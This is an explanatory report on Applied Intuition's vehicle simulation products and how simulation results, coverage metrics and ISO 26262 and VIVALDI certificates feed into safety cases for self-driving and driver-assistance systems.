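# Applied Intuition's vehicle simulation tools and their role in validating self-driving systems

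## What are these tools, and why test a self-driving system in simulation?

Applied Intuition is a software company in Mountain View, California. Carmakers and self-driving developers buy its programs to test their driving software on a computer before it goes onto public roads and again after each change. Qasar Younis, a former chief operating officer of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Peter Ludwig, a former Google engineer, founded the company in 2017, according to its company overview (Applied Intuition, 2024). Testing tools were its first business. It now also sells an operating system for vehicles and its own self-driving system, according to its home page, *Physical AI that moves the world*. In July 2026 it launched Dana, a platform through which AI agents can operate the tools (Applied Intuition, *Introducing Dana*, 2026).

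### One street, one pedestrian

A car is steering itself down a residential street at 25 miles per hour, with parked cars on both sides, when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The software that must respond is called the driving stack. Its perception part turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects and their positions. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next, planning sets a path and speed, and control turns the plan into braking and steering.

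Engineers call the car under test the ego to distinguish it from other road users. If a human driver stays responsible and the software only helps, for instance with emergency braking, it is an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS). For both ADAS and self-driving systems, the developer must define the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. An ODD might include a street in daylight but exclude the same street under snow.

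To test the moment in simulation, engineers write it as a scenario. A scenario has settings they can vary, such as how fast the pedestrian walks and how far away the ego is when the pedestrian appears, and rules for passing or failing. An observer is a pass/fail rule that the simulator checks while the simulation runs, such as "the ego must never come within half a meter of the pedestrian."

Suppose a safety driver hits the brake during a real test drive. This takeover is called a disengagement. The recording shows engineers what the driver did, but not whether the software would have stopped in time. Applied Intuition (2021) launched one of its products, Log Sim, to address this question.

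Engineers can replay a recorded drive to the stack in two ways. In open loop, the stack receives the recorded data, but the recorded car moves as it did that day even if the stack decides to brake. In closed loop, the decision to brake slows the simulated car, which changes the data the stack receives next. A closed-loop replay of a recorded drive is called a re-simulation.

Simulation tests are only as useful as the simulated street is realistic. A simulated pedestrian may be easier to detect than a real one in a dark coat, and simulated tires may grip better than worn real ones. The difference between how a system behaves in simulation and on the road is called the sim-to-real gap.

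If the stack passes every version of the street, the developer still has to persuade people outside the team, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Two checks help determine whether simulation results belong in the safety case. Tool qualification means showing that the simulator's own errors will not hide or cause a safety fault, while a credibility assessment evaluates whether its results can be trusted as evidence for the intended purpose. Homologation, the official approval of a vehicle type or system for sale, is a further step.

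### What road miles can and cannot show

One way to test a self-driving car is to drive it a great deal on real roads and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to test safety this way. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

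The simplest version of the sum assumes a perfect test record. Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

(1 − F)^n

Suppose the system is in truth exactly as deadly as human drivers, so that F is 1.09 in 100 million. It could still collect a clean record by luck, and the longer the record, the less likely that explanation becomes. For 95% confidence the luck has to shrink to 5%, so we set (1 − F)^n = 0.05 and solve:

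n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F = (3.0 / 1.09) × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, less than half of one percent of that distance.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, according to the more general formula that Kalra and Paddock give for imperfect records. Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the system is probably no worse than human drivers, not that it is better. To detect a death rate 20% below the human one, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of spotting the difference if it exists, the fleet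 would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars some 500 years.

Injuries and crashes are much easier to measure than deaths because they are much more common. By the same method, showing that a system matches the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million failure-free miles. For reported crashes it takes 1.6 million, which is about a month for the hundred cars. Road testing can therefore provide some evidence about crashes fairly soon, but measuring deaths or making fine comparisons with human drivers takes more miles than test cars can practically drive.

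The calculation makes two assumptions that are hard to meet in real test programs. The first is that the miles are independent, each with the same small chance of disaster. But a hundred cars circling the same district meet the same junctions repeatedly, and if the software has a flaw that the district never exposes, the extra laps add very little evidence. The second is that the test miles resemble the miles behind the benchmark. The figure of 1.09 covers all kinds of American roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, so a system confined to a narrow ODD needs a different benchmark.

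The formula's other assumption is that the software stays the same throughout, but developers change it constantly. Miles driven on last month's version are surely some evidence about this month's, but the formula has no term for how much. Applied strictly, it resets the count to zero with every release. This seems to me the longer-lasting of the two problems.

A larger fleet would finish proportionally sooner. With 2,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take under eight months, but that is still a long time to leave driving software unchanged. During the testing, the public would also be sharing the road with a system whose safety has not yet been established.

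Simulating 275 million ordinary miles would mostly waste computing time, because nearly all of them are uneventful. Engineers use simulation to go straight to the risky moments, such as a pedestrian crossing near parked cars. They can rerun the same few seconds on every new version of the driving software, move the parked cars or make the pedestrian run, and nobody gets hurt when the software fails. They can also run these tests often, which matters because a team may need hundreds or thousands of simulations to check one proposed code change, according to Applied Intuition's *Large-Scale Simulation and Validation With CARLA* (2022).

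A simulation result is not a death rate, however, because engineers choose how often a pedestrian steps into the road. If a stack passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios, nobody can convert that into deaths per mile without knowing how often each scenario occurs in real traffic and how large the sim-to-real gap is.

The RAND study gives simulation less support than its headline number might suggest. Kalra and Paddock name simulation as one of several possible supplements to road tests, alongside accelerated testing and pilot studies, and warn that uncertainty may remain even with all of them. Applied Intuition itself calls field testing "the most reliable method of full system validation" on its Log Sim page.

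### The products

Applied Intuition built its tools in roughly the order in which its customers ran into problems. According to *Making a Billion Intelligent Machines* (Andreessen, Torenberg and Burger, 2026), an account from a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in the company, a simulator for planning came first and one for perception second. Tools for managing data and running millions of simulations followed. Later launches have firmer dates: Log Sim in September 2021 (some customers already had it), Synthetic Datasets in August 2022 and Neural Sim in January 2025.

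Several of the tools have been renamed, which makes older documents confusing. Applied Intuition confirms that Simian became Object Sim, Orbis became Cloud Engine and Basis became Validation Toolset. Spectral became Sensor Sim (Applied Intuition, 2022). Log Sim was first called Logstream. Data Explorer was formerly Strada, and the old name still appears in the web address of its product page. The table lists Neural Sim and Synthetic Datasets under their current names only.

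| Original name | Current name | What goes in | What comes out | Part of the stack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simian | Object Sim | Scenarios, maps and the software under test | Repeatable simulations with results to analyze | Prediction, planning and control |
| Spectral | Sensor Sim | 3D worlds and models of specific sensors | Simulated sensor data, with exact labels for what is in the scene | Perception, or the full stack |
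| Logstream | Log Sim | Recorded drives | Open-loop replays, re-simulations and new scenarios | Perception, localization and planning |
| — | Neural Sim | Recorded drives | Reconstructed 3D scenes that yield fresh sensor data as the ego moves | The full stack, from sensors to control |
| Orbis | Cloud Engine | Simulations to run after a code change or on a schedule | Results, playback, logs and plots from large batches | None itself; it runs the simulators |
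| Basis | Validation Toolset | Requirements, test cases and test results | Reports on performance and coverage, linked to requirements | None itself; it organizes the evidence |
| Strada | Data Explorer | Recorded drives | Searchable events, exported sensor data and scenarios | None itself; it finds material for tests |
| — | Synthetic Datasets | A description of the data wanted, or logs or scenarios | Labeled artificial sensor data | None; it supplies training data for perception |

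Simian and Spectral test different parts of the self-driving software. Simian simulates objects and their movements without rendering the street, so it runs on ordinary processors, according to Applied Intuition. Spectral simulates what each sensor would pick up, and Applied Intuition lists cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors among those it can model. A car whose planner brakes correctly for a pedestrian in Simian may therefore still hit one on the road if its perception software doesn't detect them.

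Neural Sim is an alternative to recorded drives and hand-built worlds. A recording is realistic until the simulated car leaves the real car's path, because the recorded camera images then show the street from the wrong place. Building the street by hand avoids this problem but takes time and manual effort. Applied Intuition's *Introducing Neural Sim* (2025) presents automatic reconstruction from drive logs as the way to get both realism and closed-loop control.

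Unlike the other tools, Synthetic Datasets helps train perception systems. Applied Intuition's *Announcing Synthetic Datasets for ML Applications* (2022) recommends it particularly for rare events, which are slow and costly to collect on the road. If a team also tests in Spectral, and the training and test images share the same flaws, the system can learn those flaws and score well by relying on them, a problem that only real sensor data will expose.

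The remaining products help engineers manage large volumes of data and tests. Applied Intuition says a test car can record terabytes in a day, and Data Explorer lets engineers search those recordings in plain language, using phrases such as "pedestrians jaywalking". When the company described the search tool in *AI for Mining Massive Autonomy Datasets* (2025), the tool looked at single camera frames and did not account for movement between them. Validation Toolset tracks which requirement each test serves, and Applied Intuition says it covers tests on hardware and test tracks as well as simulations. Customers do not have to buy the whole suite, since Cloud Engine and Validation Toolset also work with CARLA, a free open-source simulator.

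After the safety driver brakes for the pedestrian on the residential street, the recording goes into Data Explorer, where an engineer finds the moment and searches other drives for similar ones. Log Sim re-simulates the drive past the point where the driver took over, to check whether the self-driving software would have stopped on its own. If not, the engineers turn the event into a scenario and vary it in Simian, or rebuild the street in Neural Sim if the fault lies in what the cameras picked up. Cloud Engine reruns the resulting tests whenever somebody changes the code. In Validation Toolset, the team can compare the results with the requirement that the car stop for people who step into the road. Applied Intuition (2025) describes doing much the same with Neural Sim tests of its own self-driving system.

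## How do the simulators turn a road event into a repeatable test?

### Scripted traffic in Simian

To recreate the residential street in Simian, an engineer places the ego and the pedestrian on a map and scripts the pedestrian's movement. The script can be as simple as "wait, then walk" or follow a path drawn by hand. Other cars can run on behavior models instead. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic research, adjusts a simulated car's speed to the traffic around it, and a companion model, MOBIL, handles lane changes. Applied Intuition also offers models that learn driving habits from recorded drives.

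The timing of a pedestrian's movement needs care because the ego's behavior changes with each version of the stack. If the pedestrian always steps out four seconds into the run and next month's stack drives more slowly, the ego may arrive after the pedestrian has crossed. Applied Intuition's *Creating High-Quality Simulation Test Cases for ADAS and AD Testing* (2023) recommends trigger conditions, which start a movement when something happens in the simulation, such as the ego coming within a set distance.

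The engineer then replaces single numbers with lists of values, and Simian runs the combinations in what engineers call a parameter sweep. For a car that brakes in front of the ego, six ego speeds, five gaps, four braking rates and three road surfaces make 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 variants, each with exact values. Five more settings with five values each would bring the total to 1,125,000. In its validation handbook, Applied Intuition (2022) describes a test of a car cutting in ahead of the ego that would take 1.6 million variations to cover exhaustively, without varying the weather or map. It advises customers to sample the informative variants rather than run them all.

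A large sweep can still test very little. Applied Intuition gives the example of a car that runs a red light at anywhere from 5 to 20 meters per second. The car starts from the same place at every speed, so in more than half the variants it has already crossed by the time the ego reaches the junction, and the stack passes without doing anything. In the variants that require a response, the car is moving slowly, which is rare on real roads and makes it easier to avoid. The results would nevertheless show a pass across the whole range. The remedy is to make the car reach the crossing point at the same moment in every variant, so that the two collide unless the ego reacts.

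The 360 braking variants have the same weakness. Almost any stack will stop in time at the lowest speed with the widest gap, and perhaps none could at the highest speed with the shortest gap on ice. The pass rate therefore depends heavily on the values the engineer chose.

Observers can catch some of these faults. Global observers apply the same safety and comfort limits in every scenario, such as a minimum distance to pedestrians or a cap on harsh braking. Core intent observers check that the ego did what the scenario required, such as completing a left turn. Validity observers check the test itself, such as whether the ego and the pedestrian ever came near each other. The ego passes only if every observer passes.

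A simulated test is useful only if it gives the same result each time it runs. Engineers call a program deterministic if the same input always leads to the same output through the same intermediate steps. Applied Intuition's *Why Determinism Matters for Successful ADAS and AD Development* (2023) describes a hypothetical stack that has 10 milliseconds to produce each control command. If the stack runs late, the simulated car continues with the previous command. After a new perception module slows the stack down, a thousand runs differ only in how busy the computer is, but the result visibly changes in about 1% of them. In some of those, the simulated car turns left into the path of an oncoming car.

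Applied Intuition's simulator makes tests repeatable by keeping its own clock, which does not advance until each part of the software has the inputs it needs. It also fixes the starting values of any random-number generators. Some functions that run on graphics processors can still vary between runs, though the company says they do not affect results at a large scale.

In the left-turn example, the deterministic test would give the same result every time, but the real car could still miss its deadline because the clock doesn't wait for the software on the road. Applied Intuition therefore advises teams to build a separate real-time mode for driving. The company also writes that with a deterministic stack one simulation "proves success for a given scenario", but this is true only of the software's logic in that exact variant. Teams need a separate test on the car's own computer to check for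 late commands.

Because Simian bypasses camera, lidar and radar processing, the planner receives the pedestrian's position even when a van would have hidden her from a real camera. *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes models that partly fix this by adding errors to the perfect list of objects, such as positions that drift over time or people who vanish behind obstacles. The planner then has to cope with imperfect perception, but the simulation still doesn't test the team's own perception software.

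### Simulated sensors in Spectral

Spectral generates the sensor data that Simian leaves out. It starts from a 3D street whose surfaces have physical properties and uses physically based rendering to calculate how light, laser pulses or radar waves travel from source to surface to sensor. A model of the particular sensor then adds flaws such as camera noise. Applied Intuition's *From Procedural Generation to Determinism* (2020) describes this work as "taking something perfect and making it worse in very intentional ways".

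To test for sensor errors caused by reflections, a perception team needs a simulator that reproduces those errors. Rasterization, the traditional way of drawing 3D scenes, is fast but only approximates reflections, while ray tracing follows rays as they bounce. Applied Intuition's *Achieving Higher Fidelity Sensor Models with Ray Tracing and Vulkan API* (2021) shows a ray-traced gas station where a child hidden behind a pump is visible as a reflection in the side of a shiny tanker truck. Reflections also affect lidar. A pulse that bounces off a puddle travels farther before it returns, so the surface it hits seems more distant than it is. Radar can likewise report "ghost" objects that are not there.

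Path tracing follows light through many bounces and gives the most faithful image, but it is slow. Hybrid ray tracing typically draws directly visible surfaces by a faster method and traces rays only for effects such as reflections. Spectral offers both. Speed matters most when engineers connect real sensor hardware or a car's computer to the simulation, since those run in real time. In *From Research to Production* (2021), Applied Intuition judged that path tracing took too much time and computing power to scale.

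Because the software places every object in the scene, it can also produce correct labels, known as ground truth: a box around each pedestrian, the distance to every point, and how things move between frames. People have to label real recordings, and a dataset that the self-driving company Waymo released in 2019 had 22 million labeled boxes for 6.4 hours of driving.

Spectral also includes models of specific commercial sensors. Applied Intuition (2022) announced models of Ouster's lidars, which customers could use to test mounting positions before fitting the hardware. In 2024 Applied Intuition and Luminar, another lidar maker, announced models of Luminar's Iris and Iris+ that reproduce how the sensors change their scan patterns. LG Innotek, a Korean parts maker, said it would add digital versions of its cameras, lidars and radars (Applied Intuition and LG Innotek, 2026).

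The Ouster and Luminar announcements call the models "validated". Applied Intuition says on its product page that it checked hardware-specific models against their real counterparts. But the company's 2020 account sets no fixed standard for validation and instead requires a model to be good enough for its intended use. A manufacturer's data sheet may be enough for a simple use, while production testing requires extensive measurements in indoor and outdoor labs.

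Neither announcement gives a correlation figure or describes the tests. Applied Intuition's *How Luminar Accelerates ADAS Testing With First Validated Sensor Models* (2024) does not either, though it says the simulated output "rivals" running the software in a real development vehicle. The joint press release says Luminar uses Spectral and Simian to validate its sensor models, which is somewhat circular unless someone also compared the output with a physical lidar.

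NVIDIA, a chipmaker with a rival simulator, has been more open. It compared its simulated radar with a physical one at 1,211 positions of a corner reflector, a metal target with a well-understood echo. It reported high correlation, with some discrepancies that it attributed to incomplete specifications. NVIDIA was testing its own product, but outsiders can at least see what it measured.

Applied Intuition very probably has its own measurements, since its job advertisement for a *Sensor Modeling & Validation Engineer* includes running correlation experiments on real and synthetic sensor output. Its published results are mostly about training. In its *Training With Synthetic Lidar Data to Improve Perception Model Performance* (2022), adding synthetic lidar data improved object detection by 6% over real data alone. A later study reported an 18% improvement in detecting bicycles. Both results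 suggest the data is useful for training a perception system, but they are weak evidence that a system will make the same mistakes in Spectral as on the road, which a test requires.

### Replaying a real drive in Log Sim

Log Sim starts from a drive that actually happened. The example in Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) is a car that approaches the end of a traffic jam too fast, so the safety driver brakes. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the tool works in five steps:

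1. It plays the raw sensor recording to the perception software in open loop.
2. It extracts the road users that the perception software detected.
3. It shifts their positions to fit the simulated ego. If the recording puts a stopped car 40 m ahead, but the simulated ego is 5 m farther along than the real one was, the planner receives a distance of 35 m.
4. It runs the planning software in closed loop. The planner's commands move the simulated ego, and the new position feeds back into the third step.
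5. It scores the run with observers.

An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how sensitive the verdict can be. The ego is doing 25 m/s (about 56 mph) when the driver intervenes, 60 m from a stopped car. Suppose the stack would have started braking at that same moment. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from a speed v needs a distance of

v² / 2a

Braking at 4 m/s², the ego would have needed 625 / 8, or about 78 m, to stop. It would have hit the stopped car at around 12 m/s, so the takeover was necessary. At 6 m/s², it would have needed 625 / 12, or about 52 m, and stopped with 8 m to spare, so the takeover would not have been necessary.

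Suppose the stack runs 0.4 seconds later in the simulation than it would have in the car. The ego vehicle travels another 10 m before it brakes and needs 62 m in total to stop. The second verdict reverses, because the re-simulation shows a collision at 5 m/s that would not have happened on the road.

Cloud machines are often much less powerful than the computer in the car, so the self-driving stack can fall behind the simulation and give a different result on each run. Applied Intuition names this lag as one of two hazards. Log Sim has to control the timing of signals to prevent it.

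The other hazard is ego divergence, the growing distance between the simulated ego and the recorded car. Applied Intuition (2022) warns that closed-loop results can become inaccurate when the two behave too differently. The coordinate shift moves the detected objects but cannot show the street from a new viewpoint. If a parked van hid a cyclist from the recorded car, the cyclist stays missing from the simulation even after the simulated ego drives past the van.

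Applied Intuition suggests checking the setup by re-simulating stretches of the drive that had no disengagement and confirming that the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded path. This should expose a faulty setup, but it doesn't cover the stretches where the ego vehicle has reason to diverge, which produce the interesting results.

Recorded road users also cannot react to the simulated ego. If the ego brakes harder than the human driver did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and runs into it. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated traffic, found many collisions when the ego departed from the recording and the other vehicles replayed it. Every learned traffic model tested had substantially fewer collisions. But the models that best matched recorded driving were not always the best at reacting, so realism scores alone are not enough to choose a model. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced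 the formula-driven Intelligent Driver Model in an established planning benchmark with learned road users and reported a better balance of realism, diversity and safety.

Engineers can avoid this problem by turning the recording into a synthetic scenario, where they can edit the road users or let them react. For example, they can make a cut-in tighter step by step until the stack fails. Applied Intuition says that synthetic scenarios are more robust to changes in the stack, while re-simulation preserves the exact timing and content of the original signals.

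Applied Intuition's *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2024) describes algorithms that smooth the movements extracted during conversion. If the stack braked because a car's perceived position was jumping about, smoothing could remove the fault the team wanted to reproduce. Log Sim lets users keep the noisy data, and they probably should for a perception problem.

### Rebuilding the street in Neural Sim

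Log Sim's coordinate shift needs a list of detected objects. An end-to-end stack, which uses a trained network to turn sensor data into a driving path, may not have that list. It therefore needs new sensor data, which Neural Sim renders from a reconstructed street. Applied Intuition says a reconstruction takes hours rather than weeks.

Applied Intuition names radiance fields and Gaussian splatting as the two techniques behind the reconstruction. A radiance field is a function, usually a neural network, that gives the color and density of each point in the scene as seen from a given direction. Training adjusts the function until the images it produces match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting instead stores the scene as a very large number of soft-edged colored blobs and projects them onto the image, which is much faster. With either technique, the software can model moving vehicles and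 people separately from the background.

In *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a simulator at Cainiao, the logistics arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. They chose splatting for its speed and because they wanted to move objects around, which is awkward when a neural network represents the whole scene. They built a library of 143 cars and 47 other objects that engineers can add to a reconstructed street.

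In October 2025, Applied Intuition described about a dozen realism metrics in three groups. Upstream metrics compare the pixels, objects, lighting and road details in the rebuilt scene with those in the recording. Open-loop downstream metrics measure how well the driving software detects objects when run on an unaltered reconstruction, and whether it makes the same driving decisions. Closed-loop downstream metrics measure what happens once the software's actions change the scene. The company calls this last group the "gold standard" but gives no scores for any of the three. This group is also the hardest to check, because once the simulated vehicle leaves its recorded path, there is usually no real image to compare with.

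Outside research has tested other reconstruction systems, with fairly good results close to the recorded path. *DecoupleGS* (2026) fed UniAD, a research driving model, real images and then reconstructed ones. The average error in UniAD's planned path was 0.76 m on real images, 0.82 m on reconstructions from the paper's own system and 0.94 to 1.15 m on reconstructions from three rival simulators. The shortest time to a possible collision was 3.5 seconds on real images, 3.3 on the paper's system and 2.4 to 2.9 on the others. UniAD therefore looked somewhat more dangerous in every simulator than on real images.

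Image quality drops quickly when the viewpoint moves sideways from the recorded path. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) reports a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, where lower is better. The score was 12.81 on the recorded path, 52.73 when the viewpoint shifted two meters and 63.8 when it shifted three. These were improvements on the team's earlier system, which scored 71.7 at three meters. A traffic lane is usually a little over three meters wide, so an ordinary lane change moves the ego vehicle into this range.

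The errors matter for driving. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that traffic signs drifted from their mapped positions as the view shifted. *PRG-Fusion* (2026) describes holes in areas the original camera did not capture. Generative AI can fill the holes, but it tends to add structures that do not fit the recorded scene. Methods that repair the image may blur lane markings or distort nearby vehicles. Zeng and colleagues also use generative AI to extend their scenes, because a single pass down a street leaves the reconstruction incomplete. They wanted to test whether a car could steer around an obstacle instead of slowing down, which requires sideways views that a single pass lacks.

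Rendering errors can also change a test's result. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same planner against the same vehicle several times, changing only how the simulator drew that vehicle, and got different outcomes. A collision in a reconstructed scene may therefore be caused by the renderer, and an engineer has to rule that out before attributing it to the driving software.

In the traffic jam, the test is reasonably trustworthy if the stack brakes in its lane, because the ego stays on the path the real car drove, but less so if the stack swerves around the stopped car. Recordings of the same road from several lanes would supply some of the missing views. In October 2025, Applied Intuition listed reconstruction from multiple drives among Neural Sim's upcoming features.

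## How do simulation results enter a safety case, and what do the certificates prove?

### From requirement to result

If a carmaker wants to show that its motorway assistance system will not hit a car that cuts in from the next lane, an engineer can record this in Validation Toolset as a requirement under a broader safety goal. The engineer then attaches test cases to the requirement and groups them into a test plan. The software links each result to the requirement, so an auditor can trace from the safety goal to individual runs, or from a failed run to the goal it affects.

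The requirement can't be tested without numbers, and UN Regulation 171 provides some. It covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS), which steer and control speed continuously while the driver stays responsible. In the faster of its two cut-in tests, the car being tested drives at 120 km/h and another car cuts in at 70 km/h. When the other car reaches the middle of the tested car's lane, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds, meaning the two would collide 1.5 seconds later if neither changed speed.

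The closing speed is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, so the gap at that moment is 13.9 × 1.5, or about 20.8 m. If the ego starts to brake only then, it needs a steady deceleration of

13.9² / (2 × 20.8) ≈ 4.6 m/s²

A half-second delay shrinks the gap to 13.9 m and raises the required deceleration to 6.9 m/s², which is hard braking. A good stack will react before the other car finishes its lane change.

The regulation also asks for extended tests that vary the type of vehicle, the speed, the time to collision and the sharpness of the lane change. An engineer can use these as the scenario settings. According to Applied Intuition, Validation Toolset generates the scenarios from a general description and leaves out impossible combinations. The team can run them with the driving software alone, with the car's computer or a whole vehicle connected, or on a test track, and keep all the results under the same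 requirement.

The next step is to measure coverage, the share of the possible situations that the tests have reached. If the ODD includes rain and every cut-in took place on a dry road, the coverage report should show a gap. But the percentage depends on how the engineer divides the ODD. Suppose the ODD includes speeds from 60 to 120 km/h and the team has tested at 65, 85 and 105 km/h. Coverage is 100% if the engineer uses speed bands 20 km/h wide, but 50% if the bands are 10 km/h wide.

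The workflow Applied Intuition describes ends with the team identifying the worst problems in the stack and judging whether the system is safe to deploy. The simulation results go into the safety case with results from roads and test tracks.

In 2021 Applied Intuition launched Test Suites, collections of ready-made test cases. *Applied achieves ISO 26262 certification for Simian and launches Applied Test Suites* (James, 2021) describes two kinds. Regulatory Suites re-create tests from bodies such as the American road safety agency NHTSA and the European crash-test program Euro NCAP, while Industry Safety Suites are meant to widen coverage of the ODD. The company also offers a scenario database for Regulation 171. Ready-made tests save work and make it harder to forget an obvious case, but developers can tune a stack to tests they know in advance.

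Teams also don't have to use Simian. In the workflow Applied Intuition published for CARLA, an open-source simulator, an engineer uses Validation Toolset to write the cut-in in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for traffic scenarios. CARLA runs the scenario while Cloud Engine manages the batches. Validation Toolset then applies the same pass/fail rules to every run and calculates coverage.

### What a thousand clean runs show

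Suppose the team draws 1,000 cut-ins at random from the chosen ranges and the stack passes them all. The method used earlier for clean road miles gives the highest failure rate F that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence:

(1 − F)^1,000 = 0.05, so F ≈ 0.3%

If a car met one such cut-in every 20 miles (an invented figure), a failure rate of 0.3% would mean a collision about every 6,700 miles. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles, based on the RAND study's figures. The team would need about 80,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to that level.

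The team can run 80,000 simulations, but these only make the estimated failure rate more precise for cut-ins as simulated. If real drivers cut in more tightly than the chosen ranges allow, or if the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the true failure rate could be far above the limit no matter how many runs the team adds.

The calculation also requires random draws. Repeating one deterministic run a thousand times adds no information, and Validation Toolset's auto-sampling feature doesn't draw at random because it searches adaptively for failures. This search is good for finding faults, but the share of its runs that fail is a poor estimate of how often the stack would fail in traffic. A team that wants to find faults and estimate the failure rate can search first, fix what it finds, and then draw a fresh random sample.

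*Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to tell genuine failures from those caused by flawed simulated sensor data. An engineer describes the scene in which the software failed as a short program, such as "a car 4 to 10 meters ahead, not in an intersection", and an algorithm finds matching moments in labeled recordings of real drives. If the perception software also fails on the real images, the fault is probably genuine. The method works on single moments, so it could test whether the software detects the other car but not whether the self-driving car brakes in time.

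### The ISO 26262 certificate

An error in the simulator could hide a self-driving system's failure to respond safely when another car cuts in, so carmakers need tool qualification. In November 2021 Applied Intuition announced that TÜV Nord, a German testing and certification company, had certified Simian under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. According to Applied Intuition (2021), TÜV Nord examined how the company specified, developed, implemented and tested the core simulator and its integration process. It certified Simian to Tool Confidence Level (TCL) 3 and qualified it for developing systems at ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four safety integrity levels.

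The announcement describes TCL 3 as "the highest of three confidence levels", and James repeated the phrase in the trade press. The level doesn't measure quality, although the phrase makes it sound like a top grade. Under part 8, clause 11 of the standard, engineers derive it from two judgments, tool impact and error detection. Tool impact is whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the car's software or let an existing fault go unnoticed (TI2), or could do neither (TI1). Error detection is how confident the team is that it would prevent or catch such an error, from high (TD1) through medium (TD2) to anything less (TD3).

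| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL 1 | TCL 1 | TCL 1 |
| TI2 | TCL 1 | TCL 2 | TCL 3 |

A tool at TCL 1 needs no qualification. The need is greatest at TCL 3, where a tool could let a dangerous fault through and probably no one would notice.

A tool's TCL depends heavily on its user, and a higher level is not a better grade. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analyzed a chain of 37 tools for developing car software, 11 of which came out at TCL 2 or 3. After they added checks to the development process, such as having someone inspect log files, ten of the 11 dropped to TCL 1.

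Applied Intuition is not alone in its wording. Arm, a chip designer, labels TCL 3 "high", while Siemens calls it a "low level of confidence" and *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, from the tool-qualification firm Validas, calls TCL 1 the highest. These descriptions make sense if we read the level as Bagnara does in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, as the degree of confidence that a given use requires. TCL 3 requires the most because it applies where the user's other checks are weakest.

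The company also says that tools engineers use to detect safety-related errors require TCL 3. That claim is too strong, because a simulator could be at TCL 1 if a team repeated every safety-relevant simulation by an independent method that would reliably expose the simulator's errors.

TÜV Nord qualified Simian for the most demanding case, so the certificate still saves a carmaker that arrives at TCL 3 from building the whole argument itself. The carmaker must still show that its own version, settings and use match what TÜV Nord examined. The announcement doesn't cover Spectral or Log Sim, and it doesn't help a team that simulates cut-ins in CARLA.

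Tool qualification also doesn't show that the simulation is realistic. Suppose Simian correctly follows a vehicle model in which the ego brakes at 6 m/s². In the Regulation 171 cut-in, the ego needs 13.9² / 12, or about 16 m, and avoids the other car with nearly 5 m to spare. If the real car, heavily loaded on a wet road, manages only 4 m/s², it needs about 24 m and hits the other car at a relative speed of 5 m/s.

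Applied Intuition's *ISO 26262, SOTIF, and Simulation in Autonomy Systems* (2020) explains that ISO 26262 deals with component failures in the car, while a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with unforeseen situations in which nothing has broken. For example, ISO 26262 covers a camera that goes dead as another vehicle cuts in, and SOTIF covers a working camera whose software fails to recognize an unusual trailer.

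### VIVALDI and Regulation 171

A second certificate relates more directly to whether simulation results deserve trust. In August 2026 Applied Intuition announced that its development platform had passed an inspection by TÜV SÜD, a separate company from TÜV Nord, under a scheme called VIVALDI, short for Virtual Validation Readiness Index. (VIVID (2024) describes a German research project with the same name.) According to Applied Intuition (2026), the scheme has more than 100 requirements in four areas: how the platform creates scenarios and measures coverage, how it manages and reports on tests, whether auditors can check and trust its data, and whether its simulations are repeatable and can run in large numbers.

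According to Applied Intuition, TÜV SÜD reviewed documents, carried out technical evaluations on site, and found that the platform met or exceeded the standard in every area. TÜV SÜD doesn't seem to have published the list of requirements or its own statement about the certificate. Its judgment would carry some weight with regulators, since it also prepares the expert reports that Germany's motor transport authority needs to approve fully automated vehicles.

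The announcement tells carmakers seeking approval under Regulation 171 that their simulation tooling is "already credibility-assessed". Simulation has a limited role in that approval. Applied Intuition's *Navigating DCAS Regulations* (2025) acknowledges that the prescribed tests are expected to be physical, but that virtual tests are allowed for certain scenarios that are hard to reproduce. A carmaker could not normally replace the track test of the cut-in with a simulated one, but it could use simulation to support its case for situations that did not arise in the authority's test drives.

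Annex 5 of the regulation explains how to assess the credibility of simulation results. Most of it consists of recommendations to the manufacturer, and it does not require a certificate for the simulation platform. A manufacturer that uses outside products should explain how it gained confidence in their quality. It may also reuse results from earlier credibility assessments, and this provision is the best support in the text for Applied Intuition's claim.

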